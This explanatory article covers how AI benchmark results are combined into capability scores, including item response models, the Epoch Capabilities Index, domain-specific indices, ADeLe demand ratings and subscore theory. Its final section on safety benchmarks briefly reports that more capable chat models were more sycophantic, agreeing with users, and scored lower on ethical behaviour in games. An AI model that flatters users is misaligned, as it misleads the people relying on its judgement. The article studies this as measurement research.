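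On this account, 60% of the variance is common to all four tests, while the first component accounts for 75%. The component's variance of 3.0 consists of 2.4 from the general factor, 0.4 from the two subject factors and 0.2 from what is specific to each test. So a fifth of the component's variance comes from things that the four tests do not all share. Using tests from more subjects would shrink that fraction, because their separate contributions partly cancel out.

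The peculiar part u combines stable features of the test with noise that changes between runs. Separating the two requires repeated runs of the same test, because correlations between different tests don't distinguish them. If two runs of Coding 1 correlate at 0.9 across models, noise makes up 10% of its variance and stable features make up the other 10% in u.

A good fit does not show that g exists. Suppose there is no general factor, only a coding ability and a maths ability that correlate at 0.75, each accounting for 80% of the variance in its own tests. Tests of the same subject would then correlate at 0.8, and tests of different subjects at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as in the table. The choice of method often affects the ranking of the models less than the estimate of how much the tests have in common. Here both methods weight the four tests equally, so they rank the models in the same order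 and differ only in that estimate.

### Item response models

Both of these methods treat the relation between ability and score as a straight line, but benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. Consider five models with abilities of −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 on an arbitrary scale. Ability alone determines their scores on an easy test and a hard one, through the same S-shaped curve:

| Ability | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
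|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Hard test | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The tests measure the same thing and rank the models identically, yet their scores correlate at only 0.74. A principal component analysis would produce a second component that explains 13% of the variance. This component reflects only the difference in difficulty between the tests, but someone might mistake it for a second ability.

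Calculating the correlation between two tests also requires models with scores on both. A benchmark from 2019 and one from 2026 may have no models in common, because people rarely run old models on new tests, or new models on tests that are too easy for them.

Item response theory deals with both problems. Researchers developed it for educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable marks. It gives each test-taker m an ability θ, and each item i a difficulty b and a slope a:

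P(m answers i correctly) = σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. Taking log-odds turns the curve into a straight line, ln(P/(1 − P)) = aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ), so equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log-odds on a given item.

To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the available answers. The calculation skips empty cells, so there is no need to fill them in with estimates.

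### Linking two tests through a bridge model

A model that took two tests can serve as a bridge between them. Assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0. The same curve can predict the average score on a whole test, so the calculation goes as follows:

1. The bridge model scores 0.73 on the easy test. The log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so its capability is 1.
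2. It scores 0.27 on the hard test, where the log-odds are −1. The hard test must be one unit above the model's capability, so its difficulty is 2.
3. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 0.50. Its capability equals the test's difficulty, which is 2.
4. On the easy test, the new model's predicted score is σ(2 − 0) = 0.88.

The prediction depends heavily on the bridge model's scores. If luck or a generous setting had raised its hard score to 0.32, the hard test's estimated difficulty would be 1.75. The new model's estimated capability would also be 1.75, and its predicted easy score would fall to 0.85. The estimated capability of every other model with only a hard-test score would also fall by 0.25.

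Models that score near the maximum on the easy test are poor choices for linking it to other tests, because a small change in their score changes their estimated capability a lot. A score of 0.98 implies a capability of 3.9 and a score of 0.99 implies 4.6, a difference of 0.7. Near a score of 0.50, one percentage point changes the estimate by only 0.04.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, and one bridge model is not enough to determine them. A bridge model with a capability of 1 will score 0.27 both on a test with difficulty 2 and slope 1 and on a test with difficulty 1.5 and slope 2. Telling these tests apart requires a second bridge model with a different capability.

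### The Rosetta Stone model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, extends this linking to dozens of benchmarks at once. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how widely the difficulty of the items varies. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a narrow range of capability, and the slope is steep.

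The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. The fit used no release dates or training budgets, so the method doesn't automatically rank later or larger models higher.

The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which makes every predicted score 50%. It then adjusts the values to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, and usually finishes within seconds. The quantity it minimises also includes a regularisation term, a penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out this least-squares method in full, for M models and B benchmarks:

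minimise Σ(predicted − observed)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × (Σα_b² + ΣD_b² + ΣC_m²)

Without the penalty, a model that scored 100% on everything would have no finite capability, since a higher value would always fit slightly better. The penalty is otherwise mild, because the multiplier is only about 0.0004 with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. At that level, a capability of 3 is penalized about as much as an error of six percentage points in fitting one score.

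The denominator M + 2B − 2 counts the values that the scores must determine. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. That makes 255, and the paper's 1,324 scores provide about five for each. Two of the 255 are subtracted because the scores leave the scale undetermined in two ways:

- Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.
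- Multiplying every slope by some number k and dividing every capability and difficulty by k also leaves the predictions unchanged. A slope of 1 and a gap of 2 predict the same score as a slope of 2 and a gap of 1.

The researchers resolved this by using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, as an anchor with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This fixes the scale's zero and unit without affecting how well the equation fits. When they repeated the analysis with other benchmarks as anchors, the estimated capabilities changed little.

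On the resulting scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The researchers consider the ranking broadly consistent with people's experience of the models, which is a useful but loose check. They also say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. That may be why o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scores about the same as the much larger Claude Opus 4 (2.29 against 2.26).

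The choice of benchmarks also affects trends. In the main analysis, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the equation 100 times, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the trend does not depend on any small group of benchmarks. Dropping benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, because every subset would have it too.

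The difficulty estimates are less certain than the capability estimates, especially for new benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, the results lie on the flat part of the curve, where a hard test and an almost impossible one produce nearly the same scores. The researchers think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### From the Rosetta Stone model to the ECI

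The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve, with the capabilities stretched and shifted so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The paper gives these two models capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit equals about 24 points. Readers can compare the converted values with those Epoch AI published from a separate fit to 1,123 scores.

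| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to the ECI scale | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 136.5 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |

Most of the values agree to within a point, but the values for o3 differ by more than two. Such gaps can arise because the index depends on which scores go into it. Epoch fits all the models together, so a new benchmark or batch of results can shift a model's value even if nobody has retested that model.

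Points on the ECI have no meaning on their own, but the curve converts them back into expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
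| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Scores of 20% and 80% have log-odds of −1.39 and +1.39, so the distance between them is 2.77 divided by the slope. ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

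Scores near the middle of the curve also place a model on the scale more precisely than scores near the ends. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an error of two percentage points corresponds to 0.8 ECI points near a score of 50%, but about 4 points near 95%.

### What goes into the current index

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer keys. If g is the score from random guessing and c is the highest score that correct answers can earn, the adjusted score is

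(raw score − g)/(c − g)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43%, so c is 57% and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

Epoch also takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning efforts and other settings, so one row of its table may combine a coding score from one setting with a maths score from another. A buyer who runs the model under a single setting may not get all those scores. Models that people have tested under many settings also have more chances of a lucky high score.

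The minimum of four benchmarks has become stricter. According to Epoch AI, a model now qualifies only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The main improvement is in the error bars. The original paper had set them by shifting one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse, a rule that does not correspond to any particular probability.

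A Bayesian fit starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. Epoch uses wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty. Combining the priors with the scores produces a posterior distribution, from which the program draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is the average of its capability values across these draws, and the middle 90% of those values gives its credible interval. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which its capability is higher.

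For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that the order is reversed. These figures depend on the assumptions that a single scale describes both models and that these benchmarks are the right ones, so they understate the uncertainty about which model would serve a particular buyer better.

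The new version fixes the scale without relying on WinoGrande. In each draw, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must multiply to 1. A linear conversion then puts the two anchor models at 130 and 150, so they have no intervals, and every other model's interval is for its position relative to the anchors. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The difference of less than one point is only weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 is stronger.

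The Bayesian fit also treats misses differently. Least squares counts a five-point miss equally wherever it occurs. The new version uses a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1, and lets each benchmark have its own noise level σ_b. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

With σ_b = 0.1, this gives 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A score that differs from its expected value by five points is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range, but is strong evidence against the estimate near 0% or 100%.

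One drawback of the beta distribution is that it cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes these scores to 0.001 and 0.999. Using 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would hardly matter in least squares, but the beta distribution calculation involves the logarithm of the distance from 1, which changes considerably. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes this problem. The choice of replacement value affects strong models most, because they get perfect scores most often.

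### How much a single number captures

The Rosetta Stone equation predicts scores fairly well. R² is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions reproduce, and 1 would be a perfect fit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. At an R² of 0.71, predictions still typically miss by just over half the benchmark's standard deviation, or about 11 points if the standard deviation is 20.

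These figures describe scores that the researchers had also used to fit the equation. For a harder test, they used cross-validation, dividing the scores into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The R² for all benchmarks together was 0.86, but that is partly because the equation accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others. The lower figures are more useful for comparing models on one benchmark.

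The researchers ran the same test with the S-curve replaced by a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The mean squared error was 0.0095, almost the same as with the S-curve. The scores are therefore not enough to determine which shape is right, and the equal spacing of ECI points depends on which one is chosen.

Models with about the same overall capability can differ widely on a particular benchmark. In Epoch AI's published fit, Falcon-40B has an ECI of 104.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has 104.2. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Falcon scores 25% and the Qwen model scores 66%, so the index wouldn't help someone choose between them for arithmetic.

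Epoch AI justifies a single index by the correlations between benchmarks. It calculated rank correlations, which avoid the problem of floors and ceilings because they compare the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 for a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. With the benchmarks sorted by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If four tests formed two pairs, like the coding and maths tests above, with correlations of 0.79 within each pair and 0.68 between tests from different pairs, the first component would account for 79% of the variance and the second for 11%.

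Two features of the data weaken this evidence. First, only five models are in common, so the rank correlation is very imprecise, and even a value of 0.9 could plausibly be due to chance. Second, as Epoch points out, the models' release dates span a wide range. Epoch's METR time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

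Suppose that two benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, so their scores do not correlate among models released at the same time, but later models do better on both. If release date accounts for three quarters of the variance on each benchmark, the two will correlate at 0.75 in the full table, which is higher than Epoch's median. A correlation of this size could therefore come from a single underlying ability or from separate abilities that developers have improved together.

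The distinction matters little for tracking progress over years, because the user wants a measure of what has improved across the board. It matters a great deal when choosing between two models released in the same month, because the relevant correlations are then those among models of similar age, which may well be lower.

The ECI's correlation with its own benchmarks is weak evidence for the index, because each benchmark helped to determine the index and a high correlation is therefore expected. The median correlation is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. The low end is more informative, because it shows that at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index despite contributing to it.

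### One dimension and average scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that a single number cannot fully describe what models can do. The paper assumes one dimension for simplicity, to find out whether the simplest version gives useful results. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, on which Claude models tend to stand out. A single scale cannot represent such differences, so they become part of the errors, and a model that excels in one domain can get a low overall score.

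The other simplification is the use of average scores instead of answers to individual items. Developers rarely publish item-level answers, but average scores exist for many benchmarks going back years. This allowed the researchers to cover a longer period than earlier item response studies of language models.

However, averages discard information about which items a model solved. Two models can both score 50% on a benchmark, one by solving the easier half of the items and the other by solving a scattered selection. An item response model fitted to individual answers could capture this difference, but the Rosetta Stone equation treats the two results as identical. It also gives a score on 200 items the same weight as a score on 10,000, because its least-squares formula doesn't account for test size.

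The method also doesn't account for whether benchmarks are parts of the same test. In the researchers' example, someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty. The questions and answers stay the same, but there are now two scores to predict instead of one, so the benchmark has about twice as much influence as before. With item-level data, splitting the benchmark would make no difference.

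The Bayesian version still uses one average per benchmark, so the problem remains. When a model has results on both the old and new versions of a FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI avoids double counting by including only the new one in the fit. But its list also contains ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and two versions of CL-bench, so a model that is unusually good at ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, can gain from that strength twice.

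## Measuring what is specific to a domain

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Alexander Barry and Lee report in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026) that the order was reversed on software engineering benchmarks alone, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. Astra scored 170 on maths. A company that used the general index to choose a coding model might well have picked the one that was weaker at coding.

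The index also can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Researchers have four main ways to measure domain-specific differences that a shared measure doesn't capture. They can examine the errors of the general fit, compute an index from one domain's benchmarks, fit a statistical model with several abilities, or rate what tasks demand and score AI models against those ratings.

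### Residuals from the general fit

A residual is the gap between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score its general capability predicts:

residual = score(m, b) − σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

If a model scores above the general fit's predictions on most coding benchmarks, it is better at coding than its general value suggests. The fit already produces these differences between actual and predicted scores, called residuals, so they take no extra work to compute. But a percentage point corresponds to a larger difference in capability on benchmarks with shallower slopes. Near a score of 50%, a residual of ten percentage points corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 2 on ARC-AGI.

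Residuals also understate how uneven a model is, because the domain's own benchmarks helped to set the model's general value. Suppose half of a model's benchmarks are in coding, and it performs 10 ECI points better on those than on the rest. Its general value will land roughly in the middle, so the residuals will be about +5 in coding and −5 elsewhere. They would be the same whether the model is unusually good at coding or unusually bad at everything else.

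Any one residual may be noise, but a pattern that recurs across several benchmarks is more convincing. Principal component analysis is one way to look for such patterns.

### A second component typical of Claude

Greg Burnham ran that search in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, then filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks. Burnham compared the remaining components with those of random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce.

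These benchmarks have the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
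| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and maths, than its overall level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

The maths part of this profile has the least support. By squared weight, the four agentic benchmarks account for 54% of the component and the single maths benchmark for 7%. The way Burnham filled the gaps may also have strengthened the pattern, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models.

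Later results do support the maths part. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software, and worse on maths, than their general values implied. The maths gap may be closing, since it was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham also gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much. On the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and every score rises with it. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

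Training has produced both narrow and broad capabilities in the past. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Either explanation would produce a large first component, so the correlations can't show which is right. The explanations imply different results on tasks that developers have not worked on. Burnham suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual, with no leaked items, and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. If they do, that favours the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the sample of available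 tests.

A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two otherwise identical models, giving one of them extra data in a single domain, and seeing which other scores rise.

The existing evidence slightly favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at maths. Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. But training in those environments might also improve performance elsewhere, in which case the spending fits the deep explanation too. Claude's shrinking maths gap is just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have trained its models specifically on maths, or their progress in coding may have carried over to maths.

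The answer matters most to people with unusual tasks. If the contingent explanation is right, a model's high general value is a poor guide to how well it will do work that no developer has trained models for.

### Separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for single domains. For maths and software engineering, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit and re-estimates every model's capability by least squares, using only the scores from that domain. Epoch AI says a model qualifies if it has adjusted scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. The general index requires four informative scores.

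Suppose a model has a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155. It does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general value of 160, and less well on other benchmarks. On a maths benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a typical model with a general value of 155 would score 62%, but this one should score about 73%. Because the general value includes the maths results, the gap between maths and the other benchmarks is wider than five points. If maths had a third of the weight in the general value, the model's value on the other benchmarks would be about 152.5.

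All the domain values rise at the same overall pace as the general index, whatever the real rates of progress. To see how this happens, suppose that maths ability M grows twice as fast as general capability C, so that M = 2C. The expected score on a maths benchmark with slope a and difficulty D is then

σ(a(M − D)) = σ(2a(C − D/2))

The general fit estimates the right-hand side, so it gives the benchmark a slope of 2a and a difficulty of D/2. When Epoch holds those values fixed and estimates capability from maths scores alone, the result is C again, because the slope already accounts for the faster progress in maths.

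This limits what readers can compare:

- Comparing two models within one domain is valid, and so is comparing a model's domain value with its general value.
- A sudden jump by one model in one domain is meaningful. So is a change in a whole family, such as Claude catching up in maths.
- Nobody can use these values to find out whether maths or software has improved faster over the years.
- A model with 160 in maths and 155 in software is not necessarily better at maths by human standards. It is further ahead of other AI models there.

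The uncertainty in a domain score can be large. For each set of benchmark parameters drawn from the general fit, Epoch draws ten samples, with replacement, from the model's results in the domain and estimates its capability from each. If the model has only two results, about half the samples will contain the same result twice, so the interval depends heavily on how much the capability estimates from the two benchmarks differ. Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software is therefore suggestive, but a buyer would want to confirm it.

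Cybersecurity needs a different procedure because the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch adds 34 of them, fits all the benchmarks together, and then estimates each model's cyber capability from its cyber scores. As a result, some models have a cyber estimate but no general one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen benchmarks into an early version of a cyber index. The index put the April version of Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so the index supports the claim of a leap in exploitation but provides little evidence about discovery.

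Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also appear further behind closed models on the cyber index than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the general index in the first part of 2026. In October the leading open model trailed by six to seven months on the cyber index. Lags in months are comparable between domains even though the domain scales are not, because each lag measures how much earlier closed models reached the same level on the same index. However, the two measurements are several months apart, so part of the difference may be due to timing.

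### Models with several ability axes

Domain indices require someone to sort the benchmarks first. A multidimensional item response model instead estimates several abilities for each test-taker, along with how much each benchmark depends on each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the a's are the benchmark's loadings, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing.

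In 2026, researchers outside Epoch built a Bayesian version of the ECI with four such axes and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Human results are a good reason to abandon a single scale, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

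The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Near skilled generalists |
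| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody ran these old tests on them |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than one axis did. The axes themselves are less certain, because only 6% of the cells in the table had scores, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted them equally well. Repeated runs produced the same axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

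The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. On a benchmark with loadings of 1 on vision and 1 on maths, and a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability of 1 in both has the same expected score as a model with −2 in vision and 4 in maths. If the benchmark consists of geometry problems that depend on a diagram, the second model may not be able to read the questions. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

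### Scoring models against task demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) starts by rating what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduces 18 rubrics, each describing the levels of one kind of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unfamiliar an item is and its volume, meaning how much work it involves. Ten simple sums in one exercise are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but they demand no more mathematical ability, so only the volume rating goes up.

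A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. After checking a language model's ratings against people's, the researchers had it apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. They then ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability for each demand is the level at which its success rate is 50%.

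The paper illustrates the method with a model that has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second ability, and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that.

For actual predictions, the researchers train a separate program for each model, called an assessor, which learns from the demand ratings which items the model gets right. They measure its quality by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ADeLe Team (2026) gives these results:

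| Model | New items from familiar tasks | Items from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. The small drop in AUROC on unfamiliar tasks is more impressive, because forecasters usually care about tasks that nobody has tried.

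The profiles also reveal patterns that an average hides. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, abstraction and understanding other minds. The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check 14 benchmarks, and in nine found no overlap between the abilities the designers claimed to test and those the items tested well. The check is demanding, since a benchmark needs items across a range of levels to pass, but the result suggests that benchmark titles are a poor basis for a domain index.

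The ADeLe Team argues that fixed rubrics are better than factor analysis and the ECI because the results of those two methods depend on which models are in the table. A rubric can record an ability that every model has to the same degree, which factor analysis cannot find because the ability produces no differences in scores.

Fixing the categories in advance is an advantage, but it doesn't make them correct. The team found that the initial choice of taxonomy mattered little, as long as researchers then tested how well it predicted results. The ratings for different demands are also moderately correlated. If the hardest maths items also require the most specialised knowledge, a model's maths curve may fall because the model lacks that knowledge.

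The published profiles cover models only up to o1's generation, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to propensities (how a model tends to behave) and uses the demand ratings to predict risk before the model answers.

### When a domain score adds anything

A domain score comes from fewer items than the total score, so it is noisier, sometimes so noisy that the total score is a better estimate of a model's ability in the domain. Educational testers face this problem whenever they report subscores, which are marks for parts of an exam. *Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025) shows that several subscores in use are of inadequate quality.

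Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed comparing how well each score estimates the true domain score, the one a test-taker would get if measurement were free of error. The comparison uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. For the domain score, this equals its reliability, the share of its variance that is not error. For the total, it is

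(true-score correlation)² × (reliability of the total)

where the true-score correlation is the one between domain and total after removing measurement error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states the rule: the domain score adds value if its reliability is larger than the total's figure.

Suppose the domain score has a reliability of 0.80 and the total has one of 0.95:

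| True-score correlation | Domain score | Total | Better predictor of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.857 | Total |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.608 | Domain score |

If true domain scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from the domain score have a typical error of 4.5 points in both rows. Predictions from the total have a typical error of 3.8 points in the first row and 6.3 in the second. The two scores predict equally well when the correlation is √(0.80/0.95), or about 0.92. Haberman also considers combining them. With the right weights, the combination is never worse than the better of the two.

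The rule can be applied roughly to AI models using Epoch's median correlations between benchmarks, which are 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. With four domains of two benchmarks each and exactly those correlations, a domain's average would have a reliability of 0.88, and the total would reach 0.86 as a measure of the same domain, so the domain score barely passes. Progress over the years inflates those correlations. Among models released in the same month, domains may diverge more, which would favour separate scores. But those models also differ less from each other, so measurement error makes up more of the variance and reliability falls. Evaluators should therefore apply the rule to the group of models they want to compare.

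With few models, sampling error may leave the answer unclear. A correlation of 0.90 among 30 models has a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.95. In the example above, that range includes correlations at which the domain score does better and others at which the total does. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling error, and Sinharay's article supplies significance tests that do.

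### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A benchmark can be named after one domain and still measure mostly the same thing as benchmarks for other domains. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested AI safety benchmarks for this. They ran a principal component analysis on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first component, which explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

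| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in games | −0.50 |
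| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. The researchers concluded that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

The choice of formula alone can determine how closely a calibration metric tracks accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term for how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

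When a benchmark correlates highly with a general capability measure, its score adds little information to that measure. The benchmark may still measure safety, since more capable models might really be more truthful. A general score predicts sycophancy as well at a correlation of −0.67 as it would at +0.67, although Ren and colleagues treat negative correlations as evidence of something distinct from capability. The negative sign means that more capable models were more sycophantic, which is a reason to report the result separately even if it is predictable.

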